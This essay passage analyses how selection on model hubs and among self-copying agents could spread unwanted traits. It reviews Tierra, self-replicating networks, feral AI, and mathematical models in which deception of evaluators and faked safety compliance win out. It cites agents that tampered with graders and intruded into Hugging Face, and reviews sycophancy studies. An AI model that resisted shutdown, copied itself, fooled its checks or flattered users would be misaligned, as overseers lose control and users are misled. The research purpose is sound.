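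Rainey applies the idea to AI by imagining a law that requires parents to copy the contents of their personal AI devices onto new devices for their children. Each person and their device would then form a pair. These pairs would vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection could act on them even if no device could copy itself.

He expects the law would eventually become unnecessary, because selection would favour pairs whose members depended more on each other. Bourrat and colleagues call this process endogenization. For example, cells that stay together only because they share a bounded patch may evolve a sticky material that holds them together without the patch.

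Rainey's argument gives little reason to expect that models will similarly come to copy themselves after people have copied them for long enough. In his examples, lineages benefit from taking over a job that their surroundings do unreliably, but computers already copy files almost perfectly. He also predicts that people and devices will become more dependent on each other, which is different from AI systems becoming independent of people.

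### Who copies and who chooses

Blind selection doesn't require self-replication either. Viruses can't copy themselves, and the infected cells that make them don't choose which variants to make. Pedigree dogs do reproduce themselves, but a breeder chooses the parents, so the selection isn't blind.

| | Someone chooses which variants reproduce | No one chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces with its own machinery | Pedigree dogs | Wolves |
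| Depends on outside machinery | Seedless bananas, most models on a hub | Viruses |

Selection among models on a hub is artificial, as with bananas, rather than natural, as with viruses, because people choose among the models, not because the models can't copy themselves. If programs did the choosing instead, by standards no person had set, selection could become blind even if the models still couldn't copy themselves.

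### What human control rules out

The best argument that autonomy matters concerns how selfish traits spread. As long as people decide which models get copied, a trait can spread by selection only if it affects their decisions or occurs together with something that does. If models could copy themselves, a trait could also spread by helping them do so.

Suppose obedient models leave one derivative each on average, while models that ignore requests to stop leave only 0.8, because some adopters notice the problem and drop them. The disobedient trait will decline. Now suppose disobedient models also make an average of 0.5 copies of themselves, while obedient models make none. Counting copies and derivatives, disobedient models now leave 1.3 offspring each, so the trait spreads even though adopters dislike it as much as before.

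Human control over copying also makes it easier to stop a bad trait from spreading. If everyone stops copying a model, its numbers stop growing, even if nobody deletes the existing copies. Getting everyone to stop may be difficult when thousands of people already have the files. But if a model copied itself and its numbers doubled every week, people would have to delete half the copies each week just to keep the number steady.

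A species can depend on another animal's choices and still exploit that animal. Some orchids look and smell like female bees or wasps. A male tries to mate with one flower, picks up its pollen, and carries it to the next flower that fools him. The orchid can't move its own pollen, so its reproduction depends on the insect's choices, yet the insect gets nothing in return. Young cuckoos likewise depend on other birds choosing to feed them.

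These cases suggest that when reproduction depends on another party's choices, that dependence affects the kind of exploitation that evolves. An orchid can't force an insect to carry its pollen, but it can mislead the insect into doing so. On a hub, the comparable traits would be flattery and answers that seem better than they are. Resistance to shutdown is less likely to evolve, because it gives people no obvious reason to copy a model's files.

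People also have better defences than bees, because they can run tests, publish warnings and change what they look for within weeks. These defences help only if somebody notices the harm, and people don't always choose carefully. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that mindlessly copied habits and ideas, such as superstitions, fads and addictions, can subvert human interests, and they call this kind of cultural evolution relatively blind. Someone who downloads whatever is at the top of a list may be more like a person following a fad than a careful breeder.

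The same issue arises in a dispute about crops. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, the main intoxicating compound. Boudry replies that one might as well say that poodle genes use people's fondness for fluffy dogs to manipulate them. The breeders' wishes already explain the result, so calling it manipulation adds nothing. He is right about the explanation, but people can still be worse off when they get what they want. Boudry accepts this, but treats it as a familiar worry about addiction rather than a new one about evolution.

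### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, the digital world that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite as an example of an ecosystem, shows how selfish traits can evolve when no one chooses which programs reproduce. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990 as a simulated computer. He started it with a single program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. The system gave every program some processing time and introduced occasional random errors. When memory filled up, it deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

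Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared in Tierra. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs instead. Because they were shorter, they took less time to copy. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites by diverting their processing time. Boudry also lists deception and evolutionary arms races among the things that emerged.

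The parasites couldn't reproduce without their hosts' code, so they were scaffolded reproducers, like viruses. Tierra's clearest example of selfishness came from programs that had lost the ability to copy themselves. They could spread because any program that reached the hosts' copying instructions could use them, and nobody decided whether to allow it. A hub will also serve almost any file, but normally only when a person requests it.

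Tierra is weaker evidence about how AI models would treat people, because its programs competed only with one another and could not affect anyone outside the simulation.

### Self-replicating neural networks

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) combined self-copying with a form of breeding. They ran a population of 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a "genotype", a string of 100 zeros and ones, which a separate program translated into code specifying the network's layers and training settings. Offspring inherited this string but not their parent's weights.

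In every generation, each network went through the same steps:

1. It started with random weights and trained on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of zeros and ones.
2. It took a test on 3,000 new images of digits, and a higher score gave it more expected offspring.
3. It copied its own genotype, and any errors became mutations in its offspring.
4. The system translated the offspring's genotypes into code and discarded any whose code didn't run.

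A network's fitness was therefore F × V, where F is the share of digits it recognised and V is the share of its offspring whose code ran. The researchers acted as breeders by choosing the digit task. They didn't score V, but it affected fitness as much as F did.

One mutant shows how the two could conflict. A mutation in generation 805 switched one layer from copying to digit recognition, which raised F from 0.93 to 0.96. But copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 per copy to 5.5, and V fell from 0.9988 to 0.063. Overall fitness fell from about 0.93 to 0.06, although a breeder who looked only at the digit scores would have preferred the mutant.

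Over the experiment, the average number of errors per copy fell from about 7 to 0.04, and lethal mutations became rarer. Some of the successful mutations reduced copying errors by 1.8 to 13 percent but lowered the networks' digit-recognition score by 0.01 to 0.07 percent.

These mutations were evolutionarily selfish, because they spread by improving copying while slightly reducing what the researchers were rewarding. None of them made a network harm its rivals or resist the researchers. The experiment therefore shows that self-copying lets traits spread in a way the breeder didn't choose, but not that those traits will be dangerous. The same pressure hardly exists on a hub, where a computer copies a bad model's files as accurately as a good one's.

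The experiment also shows how quickly generations can pass when no person has to make each copy. Each generation took an average of 17.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, so 6,000 generations would take about ten weeks. The longest lineages on Hugging Face are only approaching forty generations. But Shvartzman and Ram's networks were tiny, with at most 2 million weights each, and only one of their six runs lasted for 6,000 generations.

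### When AI agents copy themselves

Müller and colleagues report in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that AI agents have already copied themselves in tests. They write that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

For that to happen, the copies would need to differ in ways they passed on. Selection cannot act on exact copies, however fast some of them multiply. The differences could come from further training, or from changes to an agent's standing instructions or saved notes, as long as later copies received them.

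The variants would also have to compete over many generations, for example for limited computing time. Suppose 1 percent of the agents have a trait that gives them 10 percent more copies per generation than the rest. Their share would take about 48 generations to reach half. An act of copying is only one generation, and an agent that moved to another server without leaving a copy behind wouldn't have multiplied. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar distinction between reproduction and metamorphosis, in which one individual can turn into only one other.

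The first escaped agents might also be bad at spreading. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had made the comparison because people had known how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and stricter regulation could have limited the risk.

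Boudry's point about inexperience is still a reason to expect a slow start, but not to expect that AI will never go feral. *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, yet some go feral anyway.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing parallel to feral AI. A new virus may have an advantage at first, but defenders update their software long before it has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects something similar if AI systems start to reproduce in the wild, with "docile and fully domesticated" AI systems helping to hunt them down. A system that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond would be an exception, but he considers this very implausible. He also points out that parasites in nature rarely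 wipe out their hosts.

The comparison with computer viruses is useful for thinking about defence but less informative about evolution. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most computer viruses have no source of new variants. Some alter their own code, as Boudry mentions, but mainly to avoid detection, and most real improvements come from the people who write new viruses. The record therefore shows how well defenders cope with programs that people design, but not how well they would cope with programs that had evolved by themselves for thousands of generations.

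AI agents also differ from viruses in ways that could make it easier or harder for them to spread. An ordinary virus exploits weaknesses that its author knew about, whereas a capable agent might find new ones. But a capable model is harder to hide, because it takes up many gigabytes and needs powerful processors, while a virus can be small enough to run unnoticed on almost any computer.

Boudry agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, because imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the variants best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

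Suppose there are a million ordinary copies of an escaped agent and 100 copies of a variant that is harder to find. Both double every week, after which defenders remove 90 percent of the ordinary copies but only 40 percent of the evasive ones. The ordinary copies therefore shrink to a fifth each week, while the evasive ones grow by 20 percent. After six weeks the total has fallen from about a million to about 360, but around 300 of those are evasive and their number is still rising. If all the copies had been ordinary, the same effort would probably have eliminated them within about nine weeks.

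## What would count as evidence of selection for selfish traits

Researchers can look for selfish traits without waiting for agents to escape, because the models on a hub already vary, have derivatives and compete for adopters. But they must predict, before seeing the data, when such traits should spread. Two mathematical models from 2026 offer the most exact predictions so far, although neither is about hubs.

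### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. One equation describes how the population changes:

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

Here y(t) lists the number of copies of every possible program in generation t. F multiplies each number by that program's fitness, which is the computing power people give to its offspring. Q contains the probabilities that one program will design another. People control F but not Q, because what a program designs depends only on the program and the computer that runs it.

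Fitness doesn't necessarily rise in this model, since a successful program may design poor successors. In the long run, a program's success depends on its "lineage exponent", the geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness over many generations. If that average alternates between 4 and 1, the lineage quadruples and then stays the same size, so it doubles per generation on average. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 will eventually overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is higher, at 2.5.

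Harris proves that fitness does approach its highest reachable value under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a certain chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever makes copies of itself. Locking ensures that the population never loses a good design.

The most important result for selfish traits comes from splitting fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. If the two parts are added together and evolve independently, selection maximises both. Suppose capability contributes at most 3 and deception at most 0.5. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally capable program that deceives as much as possible has 3.5. If both keep producing successors like themselves, the deceptive lineage will be about 4.7 times as large as the honest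 one after ten generations. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the advantage of fooling people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

This result requires deception to pay, which it wouldn't if people caught deceptive programs often enough.

A hub meets some of Harris's assumptions. People decide which models get derivatives, and the number of developers limits fitness. Old files stay available unchanged, much like locked copies in Harris's model, but locked copies keep their fitness forever, while old models lose theirs as developers lose interest. Harris's model also leaves out merging and the partial reuse of earlier systems, both of which happen on a hub. The biggest difference is that people still design most derivatives, so they can remove a trait they dislike as well as refuse to build on models that have it.

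### How accurately people must reward helpful systems

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping reduces their own reproduction. In their model, an "aligned" action is a service to people that uses up a fraction c of the resources an AI system could have used to copy itself. A "self-directed" action uses all of those resources for copying. Each lineage has a heritable trait, f, which is the share of its actions that are aligned.

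Self-directed copies usually reproduce faster. But with probability p in each generation, a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights, hits the whole lineage, and its copies then need people to restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. If the systems can't restore themselves, a lineage's long-run growth rate is

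p × log[h(1 − s + f(2s − 1))] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

where h is the number of offspring a restored copy leaves after a failure, and m is the number a self-directed copy leaves in normal times. The logarithms reflect the fact that growth compounds. A lineage that doubles for twenty generations and then loses every copy ends up with nothing.

In this formula, a small amount of alignment improves growth only if

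p × (2s − 1) / (1 − s) > (1 − p) × c

If failures occur in 2 percent of generations and alignment carries a 10 percent penalty, selection favours aligned actions only when the accuracy, s, is above about 0.86. It favours them about 8 percent of the time at an accuracy of 0.9, and only 20 percent of the time at perfect accuracy. If the systems could restore themselves about a fifth as well as people could, selection would favour no aligned actions even at perfect accuracy.

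People can also reward helpful systems in normal times. If a reward increases a copy's offspring by a fraction B, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is people's accuracy and c is the cost. With a cost of 10 percent and a reward of 20 percent, people must be at least 75 percent accurate.

The threshold of 0.86 doesn't apply to a hub, because files there rarely need restoring and models don't earn money that pays for more copies. The rule for normal times is more useful. Suppose a model that admits its uncertainty looks less impressive and so loses 10 percent of its derivatives, but developers who recognise its honesty make 20 percent more. Under this rule, developers would need to judge honesty correctly at least three-quarters of the time for the trait to spread. If they couldn't tell honest models from dishonest ones, they would reward both equally,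 and the honest models would still lose 10 percent of their derivatives.

Lo and Zhao identify two ways people's efforts can fail, and both could happen on a hub. One is free-riding. Checking AI systems takes effort, and if people who don't check benefit equally, selection among people eliminates those who do. Lo and Zhao's model relies on differences in human population growth, which are irrelevant on a hub, but the incentive is similar. Anyone can use published test results without paying for the tests, so developers may run too few.

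The other problem is excessive punishment. Suppose the people in control misjudge 10 percent of systems, and a system that fails their test loses part of its offspring. Real compliance reduces a system's offspring by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and escaping control by 20 percent. Compliant systems then leave the most offspring only if the penalty for failing is between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is smaller, systems that ignore the test leave more, and if it is larger, systems that fake compliance do. Faking wins under large penalties because compliant systems sometimes fail by mistake and faking ones don't. A hub that banned every model with a poor safety score could therefore favour models that are merely good at passing the safety test.

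Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 OpenAI evaluation of roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. This shows that AI agents can behave badly towards a hub, but it would be evidence of selection only if models more inclined to behave this way also left more copies or derivatives.

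### Observations for and against

In both mathematical models, an unwanted trait can spread if it adds more copies than people's checks remove. Finding the trait on a hub, even in most of the AI models there, would therefore be weak evidence of selection. The table lists more informative observations, along with one that is often mistaken for evidence.

| Observation | What it would show | Main confound |
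|---|---|---|
| **For:** a trait that increases copying, and that informed adopters reject, rises across independent lineages | Selection for an unwanted trait | A popular dataset or teacher model gave it to all of them |
| **For:** the trait returns after people select against it | Something still rewards it | Fine-tuners keep putting it back by accident |
| **For:** models that ignore requests to stop, or take access nobody gave them, gain derivatives although informed adopters reject this behaviour | Selection for behavioural selfishness | More capable models may do it more often and be popular for their ability |
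| **Against:** traits follow adopters' stated preferences, and reverse when these change | Breeding | A popular new base model happens to arrive at the same time |
| **Against:** models with the trait do no better than their siblings without it | No selection on the trait within families | The siblings differ too little for an effect to show |
| **Neither:** the trait becomes more common on the hub as a whole | Nothing by itself | One popular ancestor had it |

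If a trait returns after developers reduce it, that is good evidence only if selection brought it back. Suppose fine-tuners reduce the average rate at which models agree with users' mistakes from 60 to 40 percent, and in the next generation it rises to 46 percent. If the parent models that people built on averaged 44 percent, counting each parent once for every derivative it has, selection accounts for up to 4 of the 6 points. The rest comes from changes between parents and derivatives. If those parents averaged 40 percent, fine-tuning would account for the whole increase, perhaps because developers trained on conversations that users had rated highly.

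Reversals in what developers want are more informative than a match between traits and preferences, because people may come to like whatever they already have. If developers wanted warmer models one year and blunter ones the next, and the models changed both times, people would clearly be in control. It would be more worrying if models quickly became warmer but stayed warm after developers asked for bluntness. That could mean warmth had an advantage that didn't depend on what developers said they wanted.

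### Sycophancy as the nearest candidate

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its users when honest disagreement would serve them better. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sees it as the opposite of selfishness. Living things have to keep themselves going, and natural selection gave them a drive to survive and compete. AI systems produce things for people, who select them for being useful. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and sees nothing in its training or selection that would create a desire for power. He accepts that flattery can still be dangerous, because a chatbot may confirm the beliefs of someone who is paranoid or suicidal.

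Heylighen makes a good case about behavioural selfishness in today's chatbots, but submissiveness can be selfish in the evolutionary sense. If people copy the models that please them, flattery helps a model spread whether or not it is good for those people. Pleasant answers are the same as useful ones only when people can tell which answers help them. Harris's result about deception also applies if flattery makes a model seem more capable than it is.

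This reply holds only if people prefer flattering models and the flattery leaves them worse off. Experiments provide some support for both.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

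*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of preference. In the study, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. If every choice had produced one copy, the sycophantic version's share would have risen from a third to more than half in one generation.

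Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom had no AI conversations. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They didn't spend noticeably less time with other people. The harm was small on average, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support was likely to be a problem, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

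However, extra flattery may not make a model more popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of a small OpenAI model with an objective version and two instructed to be more sycophantic. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version was still right on 82 percent of questions, the ordinary version on 60 percent, and the most sycophantic version on 9 percent.

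They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Neither of the more sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

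The two preference results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version was unusually free of flattery because a second step removed affirming language, whereas Naveed and Fain's ordinary version already flattered people a good deal. Users may dislike a model with no flattery but gain little from more than the usual amount. Selection by such users would raise flattery to about its present level and no further. With only about 50 people per version, though, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for more flattery. They also point out that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as how often the models agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its honesty.

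None of these experiments shows that people would reject flattery if they knew about it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI, but answering a survey is easier than putting up with criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues found that letting people try less flattering models wasn't enough to turn most of them away from the flattering ones, and they leave open whether warnings would work.

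The participants were also users choosing a model to talk to, whereas a derivative appears on a hub only when a developer builds on a model. A developer who wants a program for reading invoices may never notice whether the underlying model flatters people.

No published study appears to have measured whether the more flattering models on a hub get more downloads or derivatives. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, which could let it spread even if they don't want it.

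Even a clear link with derivatives wouldn't be evidence of behavioural selfishness, since a model that praises a bad business plan isn't seeking power.

### The five properties of an evolving system

The case for selfish traits would become stronger if agents, and not only people, chose which models to copy. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and propose five properties to check. An ordinary hub already has several of them:

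| Property | Ordinary hub | Hub where agents upload and choose models |
|---|---|---|
| New instances without human involvement | No: people, or programs following their orders, make the copies | Yes, if agents decide for themselves when to make or run a copy |
| Persistent traits | Yes: weights and adapters last, and derivatives inherit much of them | Yes, and agents may also pass on prompts, saved notes and tools |
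| New variants | Yes, through fine-tuning and merging, mostly by people | Yes, possibly much faster |
| Selection pressure | Yes: adopters' needs, benchmarks, fashion | Yes, including whatever the agents happen to prefer |
| Access to the outside world | None for a stored file; it depends on who runs the model | Yes: at least an account on the hub, and perhaps rented computers |

Without autonomous copying, an unwanted trait on an ordinary hub can spread only through people's choices. On a hub run partly by agents, it could also spread through the agents' choices. Self-described agents already create about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. Suppose that flattering and blunt models were equally common, and that agents chose the parents of one in seven derivatives and were twice as likely to choose a flattering parent as a blunt one. If people had no preference, the share of flattering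 models would rise from 50 to about 52 percent in one generation. This change would be slow, but it would happen without anyone asking for it, and it would speed up as agents made more of the choices.

Agents might also follow their owners' wishes closely, in which case they would be breeding on their owners' behalf. To find out, researchers would need to record who chose each parent, by what standard, and whether a person approved the choice.

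Rana and Singh's proposed safeguards would help with this. They want developers of high-impact agents to sign each variant and be able to revoke it, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test in advance whether agents obey shutdown commands in unfamiliar conditions. They would also forbid agents from deploying themselves unsupervised or acquiring cloud computing on their own. On a hub, signatures would make family trees more reliable. Revocation would be less effective, because people who had already downloaded the files could keep using them.

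### A study that someone could run

A study of flattery and selfishness among models on a hub would take about two years. It would need repeated snapshots of the hub, tests of how the models behave, and a survey of the people who build on them.

**Snapshots.** Once a month, the researchers would download the records of all public language models. As Laufer and colleagues describe, Hugging Face's interface supplies each model's creation date, tags, downloads and likes, although the dates are wrong for the site's oldest models. One snapshot can't show growth. In Wu and colleagues' data, for instance, downloads cover 30 days, while likes accumulate from the day of upload. Monthly records would also show which models disappear and which parent labels uploaders change.

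The researchers would need rules for what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads, which removes many abandoned experiments. Versions repackaged for home computers should be counted separately, as copies. Longpre and colleagues trained four people with technical backgrounds to record details missing from the hub's metadata. A similar team could check the parent labels of a random sample.

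From each of twelve large families, the researchers would take matched pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, uploaded in the same month by makers with similar followings. They would save the files, wait a year and count each model's derivatives. Many fine-tunes never have any, so the researchers could then test only the pairs whose counts differ, without telling the testers which model had more. With 200 such pairs per family, they would have 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 models, to test.

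Counting only which model in each pair did better, not by how much, prevents a few very popular models from deciding the result. If flattery had no effect, there would be about a 95 percent chance that the more flattering model would win between 48 and 52 percent of the pairs.

Behavioural tests need more than one score for flattery. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both affirmed users in about 94 percent of answers. But when the researchers described the same quarrel from each side, the stronger version sided with both parties in 63 percent of cases and the milder one in 41 percent. The tests should cover praise, agreement with false claims and giving in under pressure, as well as general ability. They should also include private questions that makers can't tune their models to.

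To test for selfish behaviour, the researchers would use only models that can carry out multi-step tasks. They would give each model a job, ask it to stop halfway, and record whether it stopped. In other tasks, the model could finish sooner by using a password it did not have permission to use. The researchers would also test derivatives of the models in each pair to see whether they inherited the differences.

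**A survey of adopters.** The hub doesn't publish who downloads a model, but developers who upload derivatives have public accounts, so the researchers could contact them. They would first ask these developers what they want from a parent model, then show half of them the test results and ask all of them to choose between two versions of a model that differ only in flattery. It seems possible to make such versions, since Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53 and 54.3 percent on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the survey a year later would show whether preferences had changed and whether new derivatives had followed.

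**Results fixed in advance.** Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish rules such as these:

- Selection favours flattery if the more flattering model wins at least 54 percent of all pairs, and more than half of the pairs in at least 10 of the 12 families. If flattery had no effect, and the families were independent, 10 or more families would favour it only about 2 percent of the time. Derivatives must also keep at least a third of the difference between their parents.
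- Flattery is an unwanted trait if at least two-thirds of the developers who saw the test results choose the less flattering version.
- Selection favours behavioural selfishness if ignoring requests to stop, or using forbidden access, meets the same standards for success, inheritance and rejection by informed developers.
- The evidence counts against selection for a trait if the 95 percent range for its share of wins lies entirely below 53 percent. This applies only if the models differed enough on the trait, for example by at least 10 percentage points in most pairs.
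- The evidence counts in favour of breeding if a trait does bring more derivatives but most informed developers choose it anyway.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

These cut-offs are partly arbitrary, and other researchers might prefer stricter ones. Publishing them first is meant to stop either side from changing them after seeing the results.

In the second year, the researchers would publish the flattery scores on the pages of a random half of newly uploaded models, as in the informed-adopter test. If flattery had spread because nobody noticed it, it should lose its advantage among the labelled models. The researchers would then use the private questions to check whether later derivatives had become less flattering. If scores improved only on the published test, developers would be getting models that only appear honest, as Lo and Zhao's analysis of penalties predicts when faking is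 easy.
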